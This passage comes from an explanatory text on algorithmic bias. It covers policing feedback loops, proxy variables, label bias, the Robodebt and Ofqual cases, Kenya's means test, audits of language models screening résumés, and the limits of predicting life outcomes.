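Sometimes the decisions determine both whose outcomes get recorded and how many. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factories that count workers' mistakes. If managers watch one factory more closely, they will record more mistakes there, which seems to justify watching it even more closely.

Predictive policing can work in the same way. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 crimes a month, and the police record a crime only when a patrol comes across it. Because of where patrols went in the past, the records show 60 crimes in North and 40 in South. There are ten patrols, and each finds five crimes a month wherever it goes. If the police assign patrols in proportion to recorded crime, six go to North and find 30 crimes, and four go to South and find 20. The records now show 90 and 60, still a 60–40 split. The police could correctly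 record every crime they find for years without learning that the two districts have the same amount of crime.

If they send every patrol to whichever district has more recorded crime, North's share of the records rises to 73% (110 out of 150) after one month and 80% after two. South has as much crime as before, but none of its new crimes get into the data.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled patrol decisions as random draws from an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each district. The police draw a ball, patrol that district, put the ball back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. When the two districts have equal crime, luck in the early draws largely determines where most patrols go. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is as likely to end up near a 90–10 split as near an even one.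 If one district has even slightly more crime, its share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%.

They also found a correction. Let p be the share of patrols that go to North, and let a and b be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in North and in South. Crimes found in North enter the data at a rate proportional to pa, and crimes found in South at a rate proportional to (1 − p)b. If the police keep each North record with probability 1 − p and each South record with probability p, the two rates become

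p(1 − p)a and p(1 − p)b,

and their ratio is a to b, whatever the patrols were doing. The police can make this correction because they know where they sent people. A list of crimes alone would not be enough.

Reports from residents also help. If people in each district also report 20 crimes a month, North's share of the records falls from 60% to 58% in the first month and then gradually approaches 50%. But this works only if people in both districts are equally willing to call the police.

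In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published policing algorithm to drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded in 2010. Survey estimates suggested that drug use was widespread across the city, but the algorithm directed police to mainly poor and non-white neighbourhoods where they had already made many arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% in the targeted places, the algorithm's predictions favoured those places even more strongly.

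That was a simulation, and drug offences suit the argument especially well because police find most of them by looking. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a field experiment in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. Brantingham and Mohler had helped found the company behind the algorithm. This is some evidence that the algorithm did not add to existing disparities, but the analysts also worked from police records, so the result can't show that the records were fair.

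Feedback of this kind can arise without police or prejudice. In *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020) simulated recommendation systems that learn only from people's reactions to the items they are shown. With one set of real ratings, a filter ended up giving low scores to 75% of the items the user would have found relevant, so it risked never showing them.

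### Accurate records of an unequal past

Even if the records include everybody, measure the right thing and have no gaps, Suresh and Guttag say that a model can still do harm when the world it describes has been unfair. They call this historical bias. Their example is word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. Embeddings made from large collections of text place "nurse" close to words for women and "engineer" close to words for men, even though the text may be a good sample of what people wrote.

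Amazon had a similar problem with an experimental program for rating job applicants. Wang and colleagues attribute its bias towards men to training data from a period when most applicants were men. Reuters reported in 2018 that the program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon changed the program to ignore those terms but couldn't be sure that it wouldn't sort candidates unfairly in other ways, and the company gave up the project. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates.

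The same difficulty affects the accurate records of Fazelpour and Danks's university, where racism lowered minority students' graduation rates, and the arrest data in Mayson's court. The CV program shows why deleting race from the data, an obvious response in both cases, may not work.

### Why deleting a characteristic does not remove its influence

Suppose a lender's officers used to approve 90% of applicants from group B and 50% from group A, whatever their finances. The lender deletes group membership and trains a model to predict approval from the applicant's district alone. Half the applicants live in East, where 80% belong to group A, and half live in West, where 80% belong to group B. The approval rate is

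- 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% in East, and
- 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82% in West.

The model gives each applicant the rate for their district, so members of group A average 62.8% and members of group B average 77.2%. Deleting the characteristic reduced the gap from 40 points to 14.4. District acts as a proxy for group membership, and it also penalises the members of group B who live in East.

Adding features can bring back the rest of the gap. Like the 25 crude indicators of a household's money troubles, many weak signs of a person's race can together reveal it almost every time if their errors are independent. The lender could delete the most obvious ones, but in an unequal society income, job history and address all carry some information about race, and some of them also help predict repayment. Deleting everything related to race might leave the lender with little data.

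People can't always find the proxies by looking for them. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays and scans. The models were highly accurate, even on badly degraded images, although human experts can't identify race from medical images. The researchers could not fully explain which features the models were using.

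Removing a characteristic such as sex from the data can also cause unfairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. A risk score that ignores sex therefore overstates women's risk of reoffending.

### When more features make decisions worse

If removing features is unreliable, including every available feature is a reasonable alternative when the label is sound. But Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that doing so can make predictions worse when the label is a flawed stand-in for the outcome people care about.

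Suppose the residents of two neighbourhoods have similar criminal records. In the first, which police patrol heavily, 20% of residents will commit a crime and police will arrest half of them, so 10% of residents are arrested. In the second, 22% will commit a crime but police will arrest only a quarter of them, so 5.5% of residents are arrested. A model that predicts arrest and uses neighbourhood as an input will rate people in the first as almost twice as risky, though they are slightly less likely to offend. A model without that input will rate everyone the same, which makes it worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

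Their general rule is to leave out a feature if, once the other features are taken into account, it is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. This often happens when a feature has little to do with the true outcome but directly affects what gets recorded, as patrols affect arrests. Wang and colleagues describe a stroke model that may have a related problem. It treated colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries as useful predictors, probably because they are signs that someone sees doctors often. Such a person may be more likely to be diagnosed with a stroke even if their risk of having one is no higher.

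Lee-St. John and colleagues succeeded with thousands of error-prone features. Extra features can make up for errors in other features, but if the label is wrong, they may help the model learn the mistake more precisely.

The rule is hard to apply because a developer has to know how the feature is related to actual crime, and the training data contain only arrests. The developer has to get that knowledge from another source, such as a survey of victims, or from an argument about how policing works.

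### Two meanings of "unbiased data"

In *On the (Im)possibility of Fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about, such as an applicant's ability, from the records used to measure them. Nobody observes ability directly, so people have to assume how the records relate to it. One assumption is that test scores reflect ability, so a group with lower scores has less of it. Another is that the groups are equal, or that we should treat them as equal, and any difference in their scores comes from unfair treatment or a faulty test. Friedler and colleagues argue that a procedure designed to be fair under one assumption can be unfair under the other.

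Suppose an employer's records show that applicants from one group average 60 on a skills test and applicants from another average 70. The test may be accurate, and the first group may be less skilled because it went to worse schools. Or the groups may be equally skilled, and the first may score ten points lower because the questions use examples unfamiliar to it. The records would be the same either way, so a cleaning procedure that uses only those records would make the same changes to them. Adding ten points to the first group's scores would correct the records if the test is biased but falsify them if it is accurate.

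Sometimes outside evidence can settle the matter. The employer could try a different test, or hire some people with low scores and see how they do, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs with illnesses. But suppose the test is sound and bad schools caused the gap. A score of 60 then accurately reflects the world as it is, while 70 is closer to what the applicants would have scored without the injustice. Someone could reasonably call either figure unbiased.

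Whether to use records of the world as it is or as it would be if it were just depends on the decision. An employer that needs someone to do skilled and dangerous work tomorrow has good reason to ask what applicants can do now. If it is choosing people for a two-year training course, it might care more about what they could have done with better teaching. In medicine, records of a just world could be disastrous. If poverty and polluted air have given someone lung disease, and a hospital changes their file to show the health they would have had otherwise, it will deny them treatment for a disease they have.

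It is also hard to say what a world without injustice would look like. To estimate what an applicant's income would have been, a lender would have to decide which past wrongs to undo, how far back to go, and what the applicant's parents and grandparents would have done with the money. People disagree about all of this, partly because they disagree about what was unjust. Software can remove duplicate records and correct misspelled names without settling these questions, but it can't work out from the employer's spreadsheet whether to add the ten points.

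## How bias enters through programming choices

People who build a system make decisions that the data don't settle, such as what to do when a figure is missing or which mistakes to treat as worst. Two teams using the same records could therefore build systems that harm different people. The lender's choice of threshold was a small example. In some of the clearest large examples, officials and programmers wrote the rule by hand, without machine learning, so anyone who obtains it can work out what it does.

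### Averaged incomes in Robodebt

In Australia, the benefit someone receives for a fortnight depends by law on what they earned in that fortnight, which they declare each time. The tax office also holds earnings figures from employers, but one figure may cover a whole year. From 2015, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the government automatically compared the two and demanded money back from people who seemed to have earned more than they declared. If a recipient didn't explain a mismatch, the program divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights it covered and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

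Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then left her job to study and claimed benefits from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and counts her as having earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was on benefits. She had correctly reported earning nothing in those fortnights. The employer's figure and the division are both right, but she now owes the government money. Deanna Amato, whose court case in 2019 led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, got her debt in much the same way.

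Few benefit recipients with earnings make the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for the royal commission into the scheme, reported in Austaxpolicy, an Australian tax policy blog, that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year. The share was about 5% for the main unemployment benefit and 5% to 10% for parenting payments.

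Officials had compared the two sets of figures for years before Robodebt. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), they treated a mismatch as a reason to open a file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and asked the employer for details if the recipient couldn't clear up the mismatch. Robodebt's planners wanted 866,857 reviews with as little staff time as possible, so they made averaging the default if a recipient didn't supply better evidence. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients got in touch. Some had moved, and others had to account for wages from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

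The program also had ordinary bugs, such as sometimes counting the same earnings twice because an employer's name didn't match across records. Even if programmers had fixed them all, the averaging would still have produced false debts, because it worked as its designers intended. An engineer who checked the code against its specification would have approved the averaging. A defender of the guarantee claim could therefore say that the policy was at fault, not the programming. Lawyers were best placed to object to the policy, and the social services department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

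Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019 and, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, decided in 2020 to cut to zero every debt that relied on averaging. In June 2026 a judge approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that the scheme had by then cost the government more than $2.4 billion.

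### Small classes in the 2020 exam grades

In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, wrote a more careful rule, but the government still withdrew the results within days. Covid-19 had forced schools to cancel exams, so teachers sent in the grade they thought each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A and A* grades at A-level from about 25% to about 38%.

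To prevent this, Ofqual set aside the teachers' grades in classes of more than about 15 pupils. It used the school's recent results, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, to decide how many of each grade the class should get. It then assigned those grades in the order the teachers had ranked the pupils. An outstanding pupil at a school with no recent top grades therefore had little chance of getting one.

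Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual left teachers' grades unchanged in classes of fewer than five and blended the two methods in mid-sized classes. Each step was statistically reasonable. But teachers tended to grade generously, and only pupils in the smallest classes kept the full benefit. These classes were more common in private schools, where the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points in comprehensives.

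Correcting errors in the schools' past results wouldn't have removed this advantage, because it came from the class-size cut-offs. Ofqual could have used the same data to lower grades in small classes by the average amount that teachers nationally were overstating them. That would have unfairly harmed different people, the pupils whose teachers had been strict.

### Why minimising average error overestimates the poor

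When a model learns its rule from data, the programmers' choice of loss function can favour some people over others even if nobody intends it. Suppose a government trains a model to predict household incomes from facts such as the size of a house, and does so by minimising the average squared error. Let y be a household's true income, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean, and let ŷ be the prediction. The standard deviation measures how widely incomes are spread.

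If the errors of a linear predictor were correlated with its predictions, somebody could reduce the squared error by adjusting the predictions. So for the best linear predictor the errors and predictions are uncorrelated, which means that Cov(ŷ, y) = Var(ŷ). The share of variance that the predictor explains is R² = Var(ŷ)/Var(y). If incomes and predictions follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the average prediction for households whose true income is y is

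E[ŷ | y] = (Cov(ŷ, y)/Var(y)) · y = R² · y.

If the predictor explains 40% of the variance, households one standard deviation below the mean are predicted on average to be only 0.4 standard deviations below it. The predictor overestimates them by an average of 0.6 standard deviations, and it underestimates households one standard deviation above the mean by the same amount. This happens because the features don't fully distinguish poor households from average ones, so the safest guess for both is in between.

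The government could truthfully say that its predictions are unbiased, because households with the same prediction have, on average, the income predicted. For example, the average true income among households with a prediction of −0.4 is −0.4. A poor household could also truthfully say that the system overestimates the incomes of households like it, because the predictions for households with its true income are too high on average.

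A programmer could make the predictions for poor households correct on average by multiplying all predictions by 2.5, but individual errors would be much larger. The average squared error would rise from 0.6 to 1.5, which is worse than the 1.0 from predicting the mean for every household. Gentler options, such as counting overestimates for poor households more heavily in the loss function, also reduce accuracy elsewhere.

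### Kenya's health-insurance means test

Kenya replaced its public health insurer with the Social Health Authority in October 2024. Salaried workers pay it 2.75% of their wages. More than 80% of Kenyan workers have informal jobs without payslips, so the authority asks their households about things like their roof, their toilet and whether they own a radio. A linear regression with 43 variables predicts each household's income from the answers, and the household owes 2.75% of that prediction, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about US$2.30) a month. Economists call this method a proxy means test, and governments have long used it to decide who should get aid.

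The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, working with Africa Uncensored and The Guardian, rebuilt the model in an investigation published in May 2026. After an order from Kenya's ombudsman, the authority had disclosed its formula and variables, but not the weight on each variable. The reporters estimated the weights from 80% of the households in the 2021 government survey that the authority had used, and tested the result on the other 20%. The rebuilt model explained 66% of the variance for urban households and 46% for rural ones.

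These figures refer to the logarithm of each household's consumption per person, so the errors are proportional. Suppose a household one standard deviation below the middle consumes half as much as a typical household. With an R² of 0.46, the model would on average put such a rural household at about 73% of the typical level (2 to the power −0.46) and charge it about 45% too much. In a city, the overcharge would be about 27%.

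The reporters' test showed the same pattern. The rebuilt model overestimated 80% of the poorest households and got 16% right, and it underestimated more than 60% of the richest. Of the poorest 40% of households, it placed 39% above that group. The model was more likely to misjudge poor households that differed from the usual picture of poverty, such as those with electricity or a head of household who had finished secondary school. It was also more likely to misjudge poor households made up mostly of women.

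Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) uses the example of an imaginary farming family with an income of 11,000 shillings. Owning a phone adds 2,970 shillings to the family's predicted income and a radio adds 1,234, while a concrete floor subtracts 2,338. The system predicts an income of 18,500 shillings, so the family would owe about 509 shillings a month instead of about 303. Mud walls add 126 shillings. A weight like this can look absurd on its own because each weight in a regression depends on the other variables included.

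Squared error is one possible cause of overcharging, and the survey data is another. IDinsight, a consultancy that reviewed the system just before its launch, warned that the survey was out of date, over-represented middle-income households and contained few people from the poorest places. It called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The Elephant, a Kenyan publication that carried the investigation, also cites a source who said that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had cautioned against relying on such predictions. The survey's age can't explain the pattern in the reporters' test, because they tested the model on households from the same survey, but the lack of very poor households may have contributed.

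The government also chose which errors to prefer. David Khaoya, a health economist who helped develop the test, told the reporters that its designers could try to classify either the poor or the rich correctly, and that the government decided to prioritise the rich. He explained that a rich household that receives a low bill will never complain, whereas a poor household that receives a high one can appeal. The system's fairness therefore depends on its appeals process. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes a woman in Nairobi who struggled to pay while pregnant and whose appeal was refused without a reason. The rebuilt model is a plain regression, so its overcharging does not include the effect of anything the government did to favour correct bills for the rich.

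IDinsight proposed a replacement that first sorts households into broad income tiers, and estimated that it would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. When the reporters rebuilt that version too, the share of correct classifications fell from 54% to 47%. The results may differ because IDinsight had collected new data, while the reporters used the 2021 survey. IDinsight told them it had been asked for technical recommendations and continuously improving the model was outside its assignment.

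The old insurer charged informal workers a flat 500 shillings a month. In its defence, the authority pointed out that this took 5% of an income of 10,000 shillings, while someone on a million paid 0.17%, Nairobi Leo reported. The authority also said it groups households into bands and charges the lowest rate in each band, to protect them from overestimates. The reporters' model has no such step, so the real bills may be lower than the model's estimates. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that its version may not match the original exactly.

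The authority also said it assesses 92% of informal households at 850 shillings a month or less (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). This figure doesn't show whether the authority overcharges the poor. A bill of 850 shillings corresponds to an income of about 31,000, and any household that earns less than about 10,900 should pay the minimum of 300. A family that earns 11,000 should pay only slightly more than the minimum, but if it were billed 650, it would still be among the 92%. The authority could answer the criticism by comparing its bills with the measured incomes of a sample of households. People Daily's *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA After exposé* (2026) reported that the investigators thought the authority's statement did not refute their findings.

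The test was still in use in November 2026. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the authority had 16.8 million principal members in March, 12.6 million of them in the informal sector, but only 4.78 million active contributors. Nobody has established how many of the others stopped paying because their bills were too high.

### Compression and privacy noise

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at Google, argues in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* (2021) that some design choices make disparities worse than others do, even with the same data. She disputes the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. That belief was behind Yann LeCun's argument in the PULSE dispute that choosing one general-purpose network over another wouldn't bias a system towards any kind of person.

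Some of the evidence comes from compression, which engineers use to fit large networks onto phones. One method, pruning, removes the connections with the smallest weights. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker and colleagues pruned networks trained to detect blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the extra errors fell disproportionately on under-represented groups. Blond men make up less than 1% of those photographs. If their error rate rose by 20 percentage points, that alone would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points, so an engineer who checked only the average would be unlikely to notice.

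Privacy protection can have a similar effect. During training, each example pulls the model's weights in the direction that would reduce its error on that example. To prevent anyone from finding out whether a particular person's record was in the data, engineers can cap the strength of each pull and add random noise to the total. Suppose 95 familiar examples each pull with a strength of 1, and five unusual ones, which the model still gets badly wrong, each pull with a strength of 10. The unusual examples supply 34% of the total pull (50 of 145). A cap of 1 reduces their share to 5%, and the noise can easily obscure what remains.

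Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that training programs with differential privacy, a method of protecting people's records, reduced accuracy more for under-represented groups. A program that classified faces by sex, for example, lost more accuracy on darker-skinned people. Removing the protection would expose those records, and a small group may have particular reasons to want privacy.

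In both experiments the researchers changed only the training or the network, and the gap grew. LeCun could reply that these groups suffered because the data contained few of them, and that balanced data would have protected them, and he would probably be largely right. But Hooker argues that changing the design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. A phone company could prune its network less heavily this week, but it would need much longer to find thousands more photographs of the people it serves badly.

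### Equally accurate models that disagree

A programmer can also affect who is refused without changing the system's accuracy. Suppose a lender trains two models on the same records, and each is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants. If both are wrong about the same 40 people, each is also wrong about 60 whom the other classifies correctly. The choice between the models then changes the decision for 120 people, although both are 90% accurate. If they had no errors in common, it would change the decision for 200.

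Such differences can come from small decisions, such as how to round incomes or which of two related features to drop. They can also come from chance, because many training procedures start from random weights and process records in random order. Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured how much predictions can differ in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), using data on whether defendants in Florida went on to reoffend. Among simple models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best model's, a single model could disagree with the best one about more than 17% of people, and 44% of people received a different prediction from at least one model.

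Random starting weights complicate the premise that the program, data and case determine the output. The premise holds if the weights count as part of the program, but then good data and correct code can still lead to different decisions about the same person. If one model refuses a loan applicant and an equally accurate model accepts them, the applicant can fairly ask why the lender used the first, and the lender can't justify the choice by accuracy.

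This may not wrong the applicant. A lender with one loan to give and two equally good applicants has to choose somehow, and a coin toss might be fair. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary decisions become objectionable when they repeatedly shut out the same people. If every lender in a city buys the same model, an applicant it rejects by chance will be rejected everywhere. If the lenders used 20 different models of equal accuracy, the same applicant would probably get a loan somewhere.

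### Language models that read résumés

Employers now screen job applications with the help of large language models, which learn to write and answer questions from huge collections of text. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen of these models in June 2026 with a method that economists use on human employers. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles that were the same except for the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans. They gave the models each profile with a real job advertisement and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

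Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs of candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of pairs. It selected only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Gao and colleagues note that this exceeds the 1.6-point gap within employers in a field experiment at large American companies.

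None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white-coded names. Nine favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given how many models were tested. The other four had no significant gap. The results for sex were similar, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.92 points and most later models favouring women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the companies' post-training caused the reversal. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from its main collection of text, when developers adjust how it answers people. The explanation is plausible, but the audit can't confirm it, because the companies also changed their data and the size and structure of their models between releases. Post-training also uses its own data, such as people's ratings of answers, so it doesn't fit neatly under either data or programming. The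 audit included only one model from 2023, too few to establish how that generation behaved. It also required one-word answers and switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, and not every employer would use them this way.

Other audits have reached different conclusions. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. On average, the models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, whether told to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. But the versions differed in wording as well as name and pronouns, with men described as, for example, "decisive" and women as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues kept the wording the same, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary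 recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues, because a model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less. Keita and colleagues also describe two audits from 2025. In one, a GPT model that scored about 361,000 résumés gave higher marks to women but lower marks to Black men. In the other, adding realistic details about the company produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, even when the prompt included a warning against bias.

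The wording of the job advertisement can matter too. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models that anyone can download. When an advertisement asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit", the models gave non-white candidates much lower scores. The researchers stated each candidate's race outright and found that this label was the main cause, so the effect may be weaker for ordinary résumés that contain only a name.

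*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias from names in any of four models, including from Indian surnames associated with caste. The study used 210 résumés, so it could have missed gaps as small as those in the June audit. It also compared six ways of asking for a judgement. Scores generally distinguished better-qualified candidates from worse-qualified ones more reliably than a pass or fail did, and when a model had to choose between two résumés, its choice depended partly on which one came first. An employer that buys a language model can't control how the developer trained it, but does choose how to ask it for a judgement.

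## Limits on accuracy with good data and correct code

A system can be more accurate than the data it learned from. Suppose a hospital wants a program that finds fractures in X-rays, and it asks five radiologists to label each picture. Each of them is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94,

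so the majority label is right 94% of the time. Even one label per picture can be enough. If 100 pictures show the same kind of fracture and the radiologists recognised it in 80 of them, a model will give that kind of picture a score of 0.8. With a threshold of one half, it will report a fracture in all 100 and be right every time.

The limit claim is therefore wrong if it means a system can't be more accurate than the individual records it learned from. A system can be more accurate than those records without violating the data-processing inequality, because a hundred imperfect labels together contain more information than any one of them.

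As with the 25 crude indicators of a household's money troubles, errors cancel out only if they are independent. Suppose the radiologists all learned from a textbook that misdescribes one kind of fracture, so they all miss it. If that fracture appears in 10% of the pictures and each radiologist is right 80% of the time overall, the majority will be wrong about all of those pictures and right about roughly 99% of the rest, or 89% of the total. Adding more radiologists who read the same book couldn't raise this above 90%. The hospital couldn't find the mistake by checking whether its radiologists agree, because they all agree on the pictures with that fracture. Extra raters also wouldn't have helped the hiring model in Suresh and Guttag's example if they too had marked women down.

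### What the features leave open

Good data and correct code do not guarantee accurate decisions. Suppose a lender has flawless records, but they show only whether each applicant missed a payment last year. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 missed none, and 5% of them will default. The other 400 missed one, and 30% of them will default. If lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would repay are equally bad, the best rule is to lend to everyone, which results in 150 mistakes (30 + 120). Refusing the 400 would result in 310 (30 + 280). No programmer can do better with these records, because nothing in them distinguishes the 120 who will default from the 280 who won't.

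The 150 mistakes are irreducible error for the features the lender has, but new features can reduce it. If the lender also knew who was about to lose their job, it might be able to divide the 400 into 300 people with a 10% risk and 100 with a 90% risk. Refusing only those 100 would cut the total to 70 mistakes.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, use a standard formula to separate irreducible error from the error that programmers can do something about. If f(X) is the prediction for someone with features X, and Y is the outcome, the expected squared error is

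E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The first term is irreducible error, the variation in outcomes among people with identical features. The second is learning error, the gap between the predictions and the true average outcomes for those people. Better code and more records can reduce only learning error. For example, when 8 of 100 identical borrowers defaulted, the lowest possible squared loss was 7.36, which was all irreducible error. Scoring each borrower 0.5 raised the loss to 25, adding 17.64 of learning error.

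### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The amount of irreducible error depends on the outcome being predicted. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used survey data to try to predict six outcomes at age fifteen for children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers supplied 12,942 features for each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also released the true outcomes for about half the families and tested the predictions on others whose outcomes they had withheld.

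*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that the best models from 160 teams were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. Slides from the US child health institute, NICHD (2024), show that the benchmark used four variables and that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades, 0.06 for perseverance, 0.05 for eviction, 0.05 for a parent's job training and 0.03 for a parent's layoff. An R² of 0.19 means the typical error was only 10% smaller than if a team had predicted the average grade for every child.

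A model with a low R² can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* points out that R² is hard to compare between yes-or-no outcomes with different base rates. Only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. At that base rate, a model with an R² of 0.03 could identify a tenth of families with an 18% risk of eviction, three times the average. A charity offering rent advice might find this valuable, but a landlord who refused everyone in that tenth would be wrong about 82% of them.

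Sara McLanahan, a sociologist who helped run the Challenge, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories leave out important variables (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Lundberg and colleagues looked for an explanation by interviewing 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades had been much higher or lower than the best model predicted.

Some of the children's lives changed after the last survey available to the models. Charles, a boy in the study, usually did well at his online school, but in the term whose grades the model predicted, he was working in the basement and often played video games there. His grade average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. Other children had advantages that no survey question covered, such as an elderly neighbour who got one girl ready for school each morning. The surveys also measured some things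 too coarsely. At age nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest answer available, but her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Her average was 1.25, while the model had predicted 2.71.

The interviews suggested no short list of missing features that would have improved the predictions for most children, so a few more questions probably would not have fixed them. These stories don't prove what caused the errors, because an interviewer can find a plausible explanation for almost any child's grades once the grades are known.

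Collecting more features can also make learning harder. An earlier version of the study, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), explains that adding features reduces irreducible error but may increase learning error, while adding cases reduces only learning error. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed them to interact only in pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 weights from data on about 2,000 children.

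### Later attempts at prediction

The Challenge covered only six outcomes, and others might have been easier to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same survey, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A regression with a single feature usually did almost as well as the chosen model. Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53).

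They also found that scales, which combine several survey answers, were somewhat easier to predict than single answers (median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02), as we'd expect if random errors in the answers partly cancel out. Their results may understate the accuracy possible in some uses, because they predicted six years ahead with standard methods, while social services often predict only weeks or months ahead.

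A shortage of data could also explain the poor predictions, since about 2,000 families is a small training set. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, tested this in the Netherlands. In their competition, 147 researchers tried to predict which adults aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some could train their models on government registers covering about 4 million people. The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, with a precision of 55%. The best survey model was trained on only 987 known outcomes, but it identified 66%, with a precision of 91%. These figures are hard to compare because births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model also had the smaller squared error when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people.

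The survey had an advantage over the register, despite the register's millions of extra records, because it asked people whether they intended to have a child. Sivak and colleagues scored the models on F1, which combines precision with the share of births found and has a maximum of 1. A regression using only the answer about intentions scored 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the best survey model and 0.59 for the best register model. The register model improved very little after the first 100,000 training cases. Combining the best models didn't help, and all five top register models missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

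They also simulated how much chance matters in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. Even someone who knew everybody's age, partnership and intentions would score only about 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey sample. The best model scored well below that, so better features or methods might still improve its predictions. Other chance events, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, would lower the highest possible score further.

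New kinds of data sometimes help more. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports that result using essays by people born in Britain in 1958. An essay may reveal things about a child that a tick-box survey leaves out. But how well a child writes is more closely related to cognitive ability than a nine-year-old's survey answers are to whether a parent will lose a job six years later.

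### Perfect records and the choice of rule

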